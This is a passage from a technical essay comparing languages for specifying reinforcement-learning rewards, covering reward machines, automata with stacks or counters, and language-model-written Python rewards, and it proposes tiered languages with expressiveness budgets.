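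Inclusion is decidable again if one of the two specifications is finite-state, as many safety rules are. For example, a reviewer can check whether a pushdown reward machine ever rewards a sequence in which the robot breaks a decoration. The reviewer runs the rule beside the machine, as in the product construction, and checks whether the combined machine can reach a reward with the rule broken. Standard methods do this in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. A two-state rule at most doubles that number, which multiplies the time by up to about eight. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that the time cannot fall much below the square of the machine's size on the usual theoretical model of a computer. For a reward machine, a simple graph search answers the same question.

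Designers who follow the rule of least power also need to know whether a weaker language would be enough. For a deterministic pushdown automaton, this too is decidable. In 1975, Leslie Valiant gave a doubly exponential-time procedure for deciding whether a finite automaton could replace it. *Weak Bisimulation Finiteness of Pushdown Systems With Deterministic ε-Transitions Is 2-ExpTime-Complete* (Göller and Parys, 2026) extends this bound to systems that may have several possible moves for one event, and proves that the finite replacement, if there is one, is at most doubly exponential in size. This limit grows quickly, since 2^(2ⁿ) is already about 4 billion when n is 5. A specification that could do without a stack in theory may therefore still need one to be readable.

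For ordinary programs, Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for any of these questions. It says that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Reachability and equivalence remain undecidable even for reward functions that always return a number. For any program P, we can write a reward function that, at step n of the episode, runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 if not. Every call ends, but some sequence of events earns a reward of 1 if and only if P eventually halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no procedure can decide for all such functions whether a reward of 1 is reachable, or whether the function is equivalent to one that always returns 0.

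A time limit on episodes removes the obstacle in principle, but a checker might then have to try every possible sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. The computation needed to check a reward machine depends on its number of states rather than on episode length.

### A comparison of two reward machines

In one of Toro Icarte and Klassen's office tasks, the robot must bring both coffee and mail to the office. In a simplified version without the decorations, each step produces at most one of the events "coffee", "mail" and "office". One designer writes a machine with four non-terminal states for what the robot has collected: nothing, coffee, mail, or both. If the robot has both, the event "office" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Otherwise, "office" has no effect.

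A colleague notices that the order does not matter and simplifies the machine to three states, for 0, 1 or 2 items collected. Each "coffee" or "mail" adds one to the count, up to 2. In state 2, "office" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task.

To compare the machines, a program feeds both the same events and records the pair of states they are in. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs. Starting from (nothing, 0), a search that tries shorter sequences first finds these:

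| Pair of states | After "coffee" | After "mail" | Rewards for "office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing, 0) | (coffee, 1) | (mail, 1) | 0 and 0 |
| (coffee, 1) | (coffee, 2) | (both, 2) | 0 and 0 |
| (mail, 1) | (both, 2) | (mail, 2) | 0 and 0 |
| (coffee, 2) | (coffee, 2) | (both, 2) | 0 and 1 |
| (both, 2) | (both, 2) | (both, 2) | 1 and 1 |
| (mail, 2) | (both, 2) | (mail, 2) | 0 and 1 |

The machines first differ at (coffee, 2), and the shortest sequence that separates them is coffee, coffee, office. Under the simplified machine, a robot that steps onto the coffee station twice can collect the full reward without fetching the mail. The sequence mail, mail, office also earns the full reward.

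Only six of the twelve pairs can occur, so the search needs 18 checks. If it had found no disagreement, the two machines would have given the same rewards on sequences of every length, because what happens later depends only on the current pair. Testing could not show this without further reasoning, and there are 531,441 sequences of length twelve alone. The search also proves inclusion here, meaning that any sequence that completes the task under the original machine has completed it under the simplified one by that point. The edit therefore only made the reward more lenient.

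A disagreement between machines is not always a fault. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several machines can encode the same reward for an environment and differ only on label sequences that the environment never permits. If the coffee machine held a single cup and the mailbox a single letter, neither event could occur twice, and the simplified machine would be correct. A designer can rule out such false alarms by running a third automaton that tracks which sequences are possible, if the environment is simple enough to write one for. The comparison also takes the labelling function as given, and it does not show how many of the errors that do harm in training are of this kind.

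### Reusing experience across machine states

A learning algorithm can exploit the same visibility. Q-learning on the product keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a when the environment is in state s and the machine is in state u. After each step, it corrects the one estimate that belongs to the situation the agent was in. Toro Icarte and Klassen's method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), corrects an estimate for every machine state ū:

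q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α[r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The algorithm takes the next machine state, ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward, r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), from the specification. If the step ends the task, the γ term drops out.

Suppose the robot with the coffee task enters the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning learns only that this step earned no reward. CRM also calculates that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee. If α = 0.5 and all estimates are zero, CRM raises its estimate for that step with coffee to 0.5. By the time the robot first finds the coffee, it may already have learned much of the way to the office.

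The machine's state does not affect how the environment changes, so each of these imagined experiences occurs with the right probability. The standard proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy therefore still applies, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

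Toro Icarte and Klassen tested CRM in small simulated worlds. Over 60 runs in an office grid with four tasks, it quickly learned to do all four optimally, far ahead of Q-learning on the product. The gap was wider in a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, where rewards are rarer, and narrower when the agent had only one office task to learn. They also tested a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps. With CRM, it completed about nine laps on average by the end of training. Without CRM, the same learning algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of training.

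They also designed a task that suits CRM badly. The robot has to pass four markers and reach a fifth, which alone earns the large reward. Imagining the robot in another machine state seldom yields a reward here, and CRM helped only in some runs. CRM also needs more computation, since it makes one correction per machine state at every step.

Later work also supports the claim that the method saves samples. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes learning from counterfactual experiences as more sample-efficient, and Donnelly and colleagues' LetterEnv results, described earlier, suggest the same for a counting automaton.

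A program with access to the machine can also generate intermediate rewards. Toro Icarte and Klassen treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose events directly, and they compute the value v(u) of each state. In the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the robot has coffee and 1 afterwards. They define a potential Φ(u) = −v(u), with Φ = 0 for terminal states, and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each step from u to u′.

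The bonuses can look strange, but they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The robot gets 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee, 0.1 for each step with coffee, and 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee. After discounting, these add up to 0.9 whatever the robot does. The bonuses sped up learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the worlds with continuous positions.

CRM needs a memory whose possible values the learner can list and set. A Python reward with two explicit states would work as well as a reward machine, and the LetterEnv result shows that counters can work too. Stronger languages allow such a memory, but only a weak one guarantees it, and the size of the memory still matters.

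Varricchione and colleagues calculated how quickly a policy grows when it depends on the whole stack. In the maze task, the stack holds up to 20 moves, each recorded as one of four symbols, so there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, and the policy needs an entry for each of them in every state. A policy that reads only the top symbol needs five entries per state, one for each symbol and one for the empty stack. It does just as well in the maze because the top symbol determines the way back.

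They also give a test for when this shortcut is safe. A designer caps the stack at the length of an episode and computes the optimal values for the full problem. If all situations that share a state and the top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions, a policy that sees only those k symbols can be optimal. Counters offer no equivalent shortcut for sequences that must reverse themselves around a marker, much as the maze route does. Varricchione and colleagues show that the number of counter settings for these sequences must grow exponentially with length, however many counters the machine has. In this case the stack, which is the less powerful memory, also gives the smaller learning problem.

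### A common target for several languages

Designers can get these benefits without writing reward machines by hand. Toro Icarte and Klassen point out that designers can write a reward in one of several languages, including versions of temporal logic for finite sequences, and have a program translate it into a reward machine. Every checker or learning method for reward machines then works on rewards written in any of those languages.

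In the W3C finding, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn describe the Semantic Web largely as an attempt to map existing data onto a common language so that people can analyse it in ways its creators never imagined. On this reading, the rule governs the form in which a team stores and exchanges a reward, and authors can write it in whatever notation they find convenient.

Translating a request into a reward machine can make it exponentially larger, though. A request to collect n items in any order and then go to the office takes one line per item. The reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of items the robot might already have, which makes 2ⁿ states, not counting the final one. Coffee and mail need four states, but ten items need 1,024. The polynomial time bounds in the decidability table apply to this larger machine.

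### Guarantees that learning will succeed

Theorists ask whether an objective is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. The learner knows the objective but not the environment's transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, using a number of samples that it can bound in advance. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

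Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula on infinite sequences is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "A holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually h" and "never q" do not, because h or q might still occur later, however many steps have passed without it. In the standard classification of LTL formulas into seven classes, only the most restricted class is learnable.

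The proof for "eventually h" uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that always takes the right action eventually reaches h with probability 1, while one that always takes the wrong action never reaches it.

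Until the agent has seen itself leave g, it cannot tell the environments apart, and any choice it makes is wrong in at least one of them half the time or more. The probability of seeing no departure in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure in one of the environments is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p = 0.01 and 1,609 if p = 0.001. The requirement grows without limit as p shrinks, so no N is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms in this environment with p as low as 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

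A discounted reward avoids the problem because distant events add little to it. If reaching h gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the right action is worth only about 0.01 when p = 0.001, since the agent will probably arrive very late. A learner that picks the wrong action therefore loses almost nothing. The guarantee allows this mistake, which a designer who wants the robot to arrive eventually may not accept. That designer can keep the LTL objective if a lower limit on the transition probabilities is known in advance, because the guarantee then has to cover fewer environments.

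A later theorem complicates this argument for weak languages. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two infinite sequences with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They also showed that every computable objective is uniformly continuous. An objective is computable if a program can approximate the score of any infinite sequence to any desired accuracy. Such a program can read only a finite part of the sequence because it must answer in finite time.

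The proof replaces the objective with one that counts only the first H steps and applies a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. For a reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 66 add less than 0.01 to the return, so H = 66 is enough for ε = 0.01.

The same calculation works for any Python function that always returns a reward between 0 and 1, including one that runs an arbitrary program P for n steps at step n. No algorithm can decide in general whether any sequence earns a reward from that function, yet its discounted return is PAC-learnable, because a reward that first appears after step 66 hardly changes the return. "Eventually h" belongs to a far weaker language but is not PAC-learnable, so a weak language does not by itself guarantee learning. Continuity is sufficient, although Yang and colleagues show that it is not strictly necessary.

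However, the theorem about LTL requires the number of samples to grow only polynomially, while the one about computable objectives requires only a finite bound on it. The proof of the second theorem treats every history as a separate state, and an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about 10¹⁰⁶ histories of 66 steps. If a three-state machine specifies the reward, its product with this environment has 30 states and an ordinary discounted reward, for which algorithms with polynomial guarantees exist.

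## The case for writing rewards as ordinary programs

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation. After every step, the simulator passes arrays of positions and angles to a function that returns the reward as a number. The designer can write this function directly in Python. To use a reward machine instead, the designer has to write the machine, a labelling function and some Python to connect both to the simulator.

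### Why robotics rewards are usually code

Interfaces of this kind are common. The example function in *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the positions of an object and a goal and returns the total reward and its components. The function in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the observation, the action, the environment's own reward and a dictionary that it can use as memory until the episode ends.

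Robotics also tends to need dense rewards, which give feedback at almost every step, rather than sparse rewards, which give it only for success. Gao and colleagues trained a simulated hand with each kind. It averaged 0.03 consecutive successes with the sparse reward and 11.41 with a dense reward written by experts.

Dense rewards are awkward to write in terms of events. If d is the distance in metres from a gripper to a door handle, a designer might use the reward exp(−d/0.1). This is about 0.05 at 30 cm, 0.14 at 20 cm and 0.37 at 10 cm, so the reward rises with every centimetre of progress. An event such as "near the handle" gives no signal until the gripper crosses some threshold, and a separate event for each centimetre would need a long list of labels. A reward machine could contain the formula, since its states can output reward functions, but somebody would still have to write the formula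 in some language, usually Python.

Programmers can also add a new requirement to a program without changing languages, which avoids the rewrite that Cutler complained about. They can also build programs from libraries of reusable functions. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that programmers can update and debug one module of a large system without considering the rest. In *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), a language model writing Python rewards for many tasks at once created many new functions in the first ten rounds, then mostly reused existing ones.

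People who write programs rely on testing, review and sandboxing for assurance. Wang and colleagues run each generated reward in a namespace that contains only a few functions, such as "abs" and "min", and try it on dummy inputs first. Sapora and colleagues test rewards on recorded behaviour that the language model did not see. With eight expert demonstrations per task, their rewards scored every expert state above every non-expert state on all 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions.

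Sapora and colleagues call such rewards "interpretable and verifiable", but their comparison is with neural networks, which are much harder to read than Python or a reward machine. Their tests cover only the states in the test set, whereas the search over pairs of machine states in the previous section covered every sequence of events. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise describes reward programs as relatively interpretable and easy to modify. It adds that a program can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables omit something important about the task. A reward machine has the same weakness if its labels omit something important.

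### How language models write and revise rewards

Dense rewards take expertise and many attempts to get right, and language models now do much of this work. The approach goes back to Eureka, a system from 2023. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Later systems keep its basic loop and change how they search. RF-Agent works as follows:

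1. The prompt contains a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations, and an example of the function signature. The model first describes its idea in one sentence and then writes the function.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy with that reward. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs it.
3. The model then sees how each component of the reward changed during training, along with the episode length and the policy's score on the actual task. The prompt includes advice on reading these figures. For example, a component that hardly changes is one that training cannot improve as written.
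4. The model writes a new function, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

Eureka keeps the best function from each batch and improves on that. RF-Agent instead stores every function in a tree, with each revision below the function it came from, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to revise next. It moves down the tree by choosing the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ[√(2 ln(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + σ(v)]

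Here Q is high if a function or its revisions scored well, and N counts visits. v is the model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and σ puts these estimates on a common scale. If the search has visited the parent nine times, the square root is about 2.1 for a child with one visit and 1.1 for a child with four, which steers the search toward less-visited branches. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

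The model revises a function by changing its structure, adjusting its weights, borrowing components from high-scoring functions, reasoning over the chain of earlier revisions, or trying something deliberately different. In a task where two hands must swing a cup, one revision added a reward for the distance to the handles. The next borrowed a term that steadies the cup's rotation, and a third added one that steadies its movement.

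The task score that guides the search is usually very short. Gao and colleagues list the scores for all their tasks. For example, the score for opening a cabinet is 1 if the door's position exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise, and the score for a hovering drone is minus its distance to the target. A much weaker language than Python could express most of these scores. They determine which of the longer programs the search keeps, so any mistake in the score carries over into the search, including one that a policy can exploit.

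GRACE does not use a task score. It starts from expert demonstrations and recordings of random behaviour, and the model revises the reward code to give the expert's states higher rewards. In some tasks, GRACE also trains a policy with the current reward and adds the policy's behaviour to the non-expert examples.

### Results from RF-Agent, MLREF and GRACE

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks. Seven come from IsaacGym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor, and ten from Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands work together. They compared RF-Agent with expert-written rewards, sparse rewards, Eureka, and Revolve, which evolves a population of reward functions. RF-Agent, Eureka, and Revolve could each try 80 reward functions per IsaacGym task and 512 per Bi-DexHands task.

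Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, used the same 17 tasks. Their system keeps a pool of small reward functions, called modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of at most five of them:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

The weights combine the language model's judgement with how closely each module's reward tracked the policy's performance during training. If a round of changes makes performance clearly worse, the system restores the previous pool.

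Both teams report an average score across the seven IsaacGym tasks, normalised so that the sparse reward scores 0 and the expert-written reward scores 1. The cabinet task dominates this average because the expert-written reward scored only 0.11 on it and the sparse reward 0.04. Dividing by that small difference turns a success rate of 0.79 into a normalised score of almost 11. The table shows the averages with and without this task. Gao and colleagues ran the experiments with the two GPT models, and Liu and colleagues ran the one with DeepSeek.

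| Language model | Tasks averaged | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All seven | 0.63 | 1.70 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Without the cabinet | 0.83 | 1.25 | – |
| GPT-4o | All seven | 2.00 | 2.68 | – |
| GPT-4o | Without the cabinet | 1.19 | 1.34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All seven | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

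The comparison with human experts holds up well without the cabinet task, since every system with a recent model stays above 1, but the ranking of the systems changes. Liu and colleagues report a 25.2% improvement over the best baseline. About nine-tenths of it comes from the cabinet task, and without that task Eureka is slightly ahead. On the ten Bi-DexHands tasks, MLREF averaged 0.708, against 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent, although it was best on only two of them. MLREF also kept the best of three complete runs, with a total training budget close to that of the others.

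GRACE's results are more mixed. On a multi-task version of BabyAI, policies trained with its rewards succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for policies trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, a method that learns a neural network reward from demonstrations. On a new task where the agent had to open a matching door, policies trained with GRACE's rewards succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. GRACE also did worse than GAIL on a simulated humanoid when GAIL had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at interpreting the long arrays of numbers that describe such a robot.

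These methods take a lot of computation. GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model for each task with a simulated robot body. Gao and colleagues' system has to train a policy for every candidate reward, which they name as its main limitation.

### What TorchScript makes analysable

RF-Agent and MLREF require the model to write reward code in TorchScript, a subset of Python with fixed types. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, can compile TorchScript into code that runs quickly on many simulated robots at once. The restriction is meant to increase speed, but it also makes some things easier to check.

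The TorchScript compiler fixes the type of every variable before the program runs, and it rejects undefined names and most calls to other Python libraries. Gao and colleagues also instruct the model to use only variables that the simulator defines as inputs. A reviewer can therefore see from the function's signature which quantities the reward depends on. These restrictions limit what the code can access, though TorchScript does not sandbox it.

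The questions in the earlier decidability table remain undecidable under this restriction, because TorchScript still has loops that can run for any number of steps and lists that can grow. Banning loops would not be enough either, because code about rotating joints often uses sines, and no procedure can decide in general whether a formula over the real numbers that combines arithmetic with sines ever equals zero. The compiler also accepts a reward with the wrong sign, which would teach the robot to move away from the handle.

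Many of these rewards are nevertheless simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose a model writes

R = 2·exp(−d/0.1) + 0.5·exp(−v) + 10·[success]

where v is the object's speed and success ends the episode. Distances and speeds are never negative, so the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.5. A robot that holds the object still, just short of the goal, for 500 steps could earn almost 1,250 before discounting, compared with a single bonus of 10 for finishing. A reviewer can see the problem without training anything.

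Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in practice. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

TorchScript doesn't guarantee that a reward will be this simple, but MLREF's weighted sum partly does. A reviewer who knows the range of each module can use the weights to work out the range of the whole reward. Liu and colleagues chose this form to make the search more efficient, and it seems to have helped. When they removed the pool and had the model write whole functions, average performance on three tasks fell to 73% of the full system's, though performance on one of the three did not drop. So people who write rewards as programs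 also find it useful to restrict the form of those programs.

Gao and colleagues define the reward as a function of the current state and action, as do Liu and colleagues, and GRACE's rewards take only a state, so all three systems write Markov rewards. Their programs use Python's power for arithmetic, not to store what happened earlier. The rewards can depend on past events only if the simulator records them, so none of the three systems could specify the A-B-C task unless the environment counted visits to A. The dictionary in Wang and colleagues' interface does provide memory, with no limit on what a program can store there.

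### Language models that write reward machines

Language models can write restricted specifications too, which weakens the argument that programs are easier to produce. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a reward machine from a task description, using a fixed text format and as few states and transitions as possible. A second model criticises the machine, and the first revises it. The same procedure then produces a Python labelling function for each event. The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, which the agent receives in numerical form.

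The machine for DoorKey has four states. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the agent picks up the key, 0.3 when the door opens and 1 when the agent reaches the goal, and it subtracts 0.2 if the agent loses the key before the door opens. Unlike RF-Agent's loop, this one requires no training between revisions.

On three harder grid-world tasks, agents trained with a machine came close to the maximum reward, while three baselines learned nothing: the same learning algorithm without a machine, a version of it with a bonus for exploration, and a language model that chose the actions itself. In a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, agents with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Creus Castanver and colleagues used three random seeds for each result.

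To measure how often models write correct machines, Creus Castanver and colleagues had several open models write specifications for 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which generates grid worlds from formal rules and goals. Larger models wrote correct machines and labelling code more often. Mistral-Small was better at the machines than at the labelling code. However, another language model judged correctness, and it was from the same Qwen3 family as one of the strongest models tested. Because XLand-MiniGrid's goals are formal, a program could in principle have checked the machines exactly, by comparing each one with a reference using the equivalence test described earlier.

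The main experiments also needed some human help. Creus Castanver and colleagues list seven environments or groups of environments, and a person intervened in three:

- In a task with a locked door, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added the transition.
- In KeyCorridor, where the key is hidden in a side room, the machine gave too few rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
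- In the robot arm tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, agents learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the size of the rewards but kept the events.

Two of these corrections concerned how much reward to give and when. RF-Agent and MLREF make the same decisions by repeated training, and a restricted language does not make them easier.

The published machines also contain errors. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy if, among other conditions, no loop through a machine has a positive total reward. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the Meta-World machine, as printed, does not. It adds 0.20 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 when the gripper grasps it, but subtracts only 0.40 when the gripper lets go. Letting go also returns the machine to its starting state, so a robot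 that keeps grasping and releasing the object gains 0.20 each time.

The machine for the Minecraft-like world uses a state that is missing from its list of states. It also attaches three of its four rewards to transitions that do not exist, so, read literally, it rewards only wood. The agents completed the whole sequence, so the software probably ran a different version or read the file less strictly.

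These errors support both sides. A standard graph algorithm finds every profitable loop in a reward machine, and a few lines of code would catch the missing state and the misplaced rewards. No such simple check exists for arbitrary Python. But a checkable format helps only if someone runs the checks, and here a critic model and human reviewers both missed errors that a program would have found.

A large part of each specification also remains ordinary code. The labelling functions read the simulator's internal state, and some of them loop over the whole grid to look for an open door. One function checks whether the agent has entered the goal room by testing only whether it is in the leftmost five columns. This test would be wrong for any map with the room elsewhere, and no one could find the error by analysing the machine alone. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) replaces this code with a model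 that recognises events in images, which removes the need for access to the simulator but introduces event-detection errors.

### What a fair comparison would need

An experimenter could test whether language models do better with programs or with reward machines by asking the same model to specify the same tasks in each form. Both versions would need the same access to the simulator's code, the same number of revisions and training runs, and the same learning algorithm. The agents would also have to observe the specification's memory in both cases, because Donnelly and colleagues found that hiding it can prevent learning. Reviewers would spend equal time looking for planted errors in each version, and the experimenter would record how many they found and how well the trained agents performed.

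No study seems to have done this. Creus Castanver and colleagues discussed Eureka but did not train agents with model-written reward programs. Parac and Ardon compared their reward machines with other rewards from vision models. *RDA* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it gives its own system and Eureka the same model (GPT-5), training budget and task instructions, but both systems write code.

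Wang and colleagues' results on BlockedUnlockPickup aren't comparable with ARM-FM's. In this task, the agent has to move a ball, fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. No reward program in Wang and colleagues' main experiment reached a 1% success rate, while ARM-FM's agents came close to the maximum reward. But the two studies used different learning algorithms and different language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 for Wang and colleagues and GPT-4o for ARM-FM. Wang and colleagues also trained for 3,000 episodes, while ARM-FM trained for up to 10 million steps. Even the expert-written reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment stayed below 1%, which suggests that the language of the reward was not the main obstacle.

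The choice of language model alone can greatly affect performance. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF's average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its original level.

The prompt matters too. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, agents solved a larger version of DoorKey 2.3% of the time without extra rewards, 58.3% with a program the model wrote in one attempt, and 97.6% after up to three revisions based on short training runs. But the prompts for the revisions also contained warnings about common mistakes. Wang and colleagues then compared single attempts with revisions using the same warnings and the same full description of the interface, testing three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between single attempts and revisions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. ARM-FM's prompts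 contain similar advice, such as rewarding progress and penalising setbacks, so a fair test would have to give the model that writes Python the same advice.

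## The case for tiered languages with a budget for stronger constructs

ARM-FM's specifications already mix two languages, a reward machine for the stages of a task and Python for recognising events. A tiered design makes such mixtures explicit. Its languages are nested, so each tier can express everything the tiers below it can. Designers label each specification with the lowest tier that covers it. They may still use stronger constructs but must mark them, and an expressiveness budget caps how much memory, computation or share of the score those constructs may take.

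For rewards, the tiers could be, from weakest to strongest, Markov rewards, reward machines, machines with one counter, machines with a stack, and ordinary programs. A specification for the A-B-C task might declare the one-counter tier, with a limit of 20 on the counter. Software that accepts only reward machines could then reject the file or expand it into a finite machine, and a reviewer would know to check the counter. Other specifications in the same project could stay in lower tiers and keep those tiers' guarantees.

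### Precedents on the Web and in planning

In the W3C finding, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn call such designs "scalable language families". Their main example is OWL, a language for defining the concepts of a subject and how they relate, which came in three variants of increasing power, OWL Lite, OWL DL and OWL Full. A program can easily extract the relationships from an OWL Lite file, and a more sophisticated system can combine the same file with others in OWL DL or OWL Full. Their other example is JSON, a data format made up of the part of JavaScript used to write out values. JSON may be the most successful weak tier, since many programs that never run JavaScript read it.

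An algorithm can always decide whether one statement follows from others in OWL Lite and OWL DL, but not in OWL Full. When the W3C revised the language in 2009, it added three more subsets, each of which lets software answer certain kinds of question efficiently.

The planning language PDDL, from 1998, is a better example of how people use tiers. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, and a PDDL file describes the conditions and effects of each action. According to the manual, *PDDL*, its designers expected few planners to handle the whole language, so they divided it into sets of features called requirements. Each file declares the requirements it assumes, so a planner can skip files that need features it lacks. The flag ":strips" covers simple effects that make a fact true or false. The flag ":adl" bundles it with five other features,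 such as allowing "or" in conditions and allowing effects that occur only in some circumstances.

PPDDL, an extension of PDDL to actions with random outcomes, also has requirement flags for rewards. In Younes's list of these flags, ":rewards" marks files whose actions change a reward, and ":mdp" combines it with the flag for probabilistic effects. Most of the flags are independent of each other, so the files do not have to fit into a single order of power. Independent flags would suit reward languages, since the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared do not fit into a single order either.

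Only a small part of PDDL is both widely supported by planners and widely used by authors. *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, a community wiki page by Green and Dolejsi, rates the support and usage of 20 flags from the original language. Only ":strips" and ":typing" have universal support and high usage. The features in ":adl" mostly have high support but low usage, and nine flags, including one for safety constraints, have little or no support. The ratings are informal and not backed by counts. Green's *Requirements (PDDL 2.1)* rates some later additions, numeric variables and actions with a duration, as high on both measures.

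Some planners don't support even popular tiers. The documentation page *pddl support* describes a planner that accepts all the ADL features but not actions with a duration or numbers other than action costs. Competitions also influence which tiers matter. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the classical tracks included "or", quantifiers and conditional effects. That year's numeric tracks left out conditional effects and assigned each problem domain to one of two nested fragments, simple or linear numeric planning.

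Authors did not always declare their problems' requirements accurately. In one collection of test problems, some files declared ADL as a requirement but used only STRIPS features. A planner that could not handle conditional effects therefore solved more than a hundred problems that supposedly required them, while another planner would have rejected such files without attempting to solve them.

A newer library, Unified Planning, avoids this problem by working out the flags itself. Its *Problem Representation* describes how the library computes a list of features from each problem and uses it to find suitable planners. The features are fine-grained enough to separate simple numeric planning, where a problem may increase a variable by a constant but not by the value of another variable, from more general numeric planning. One flag marks constraints in LTL, and another marks "simulated effects",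 which a problem's author can write as ordinary Python code. The second flag shows that a problem uses simulated effects but does not limit their use.

### What a budget can cap

A cap is useful if it guarantees something that the tier alone does not. In the table, k is the number of states in a machine, including terminal states.

| Capped quantity | What the cap guarantees | What it leaves open |
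|---|---|---|
| Machine states: at most k | A comparison of two machines visits at most k² pairs of states, and some sequence of at most 2k − 1 events reveals any difference | Whether the labels are right |
| Number of counters: at most one | Equivalence and reachability stay decidable | Inclusion |
| Value of each of c counters: at most B | The machine has at most k(B + 1)ᶜ configurations, so all three questions are decidable | Whether that number is small enough to search |
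| Stack symbols the policy sees: at most d | With g possible symbols, the policy distinguishes at most 1 + g + … + gᵈ stacks | How hard the specification is to check |
| Computation per call: at most T steps | Every call ends | What a program with memory does over many calls |
| Episode length: at most H steps | With m possible labels, there are at most mᴴ full-length sequences | Exponential growth in H |
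| Judge's share of the score: at most w | The judge can change the score by at most w | Whether the rest of the score measures success |

Some of these caps help only if they are low enough. Two counters are enough to simulate any program, so a limit of five counters gives a reviewer no more general guarantees than no limit. Limiting the counters' values makes the number of configurations finite. If the A-B-C machine has three states and a counter that stops at 20, it has at most 63 configurations, and the search for disagreements between two reward machines applies to it unchanged. With three such counters it would have up to 27,783 configurations, which is too many for a person to read, though a computer can still search them.

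A cap on computation per call needs to be combined with a cap on episode length. A limit of 1,000 computation steps per call stops a reward function from hanging, but a function that keeps memory between calls can run a longer program 1,000 steps at a time. If episodes are also limited to 100 environment steps, with one call per step, the function can run at most 100,000 computation steps per episode, and a team can budget for that.

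The last row concerns an unrestricted judge, usually a language model that scores an attempt against written criteria. Suppose the score is

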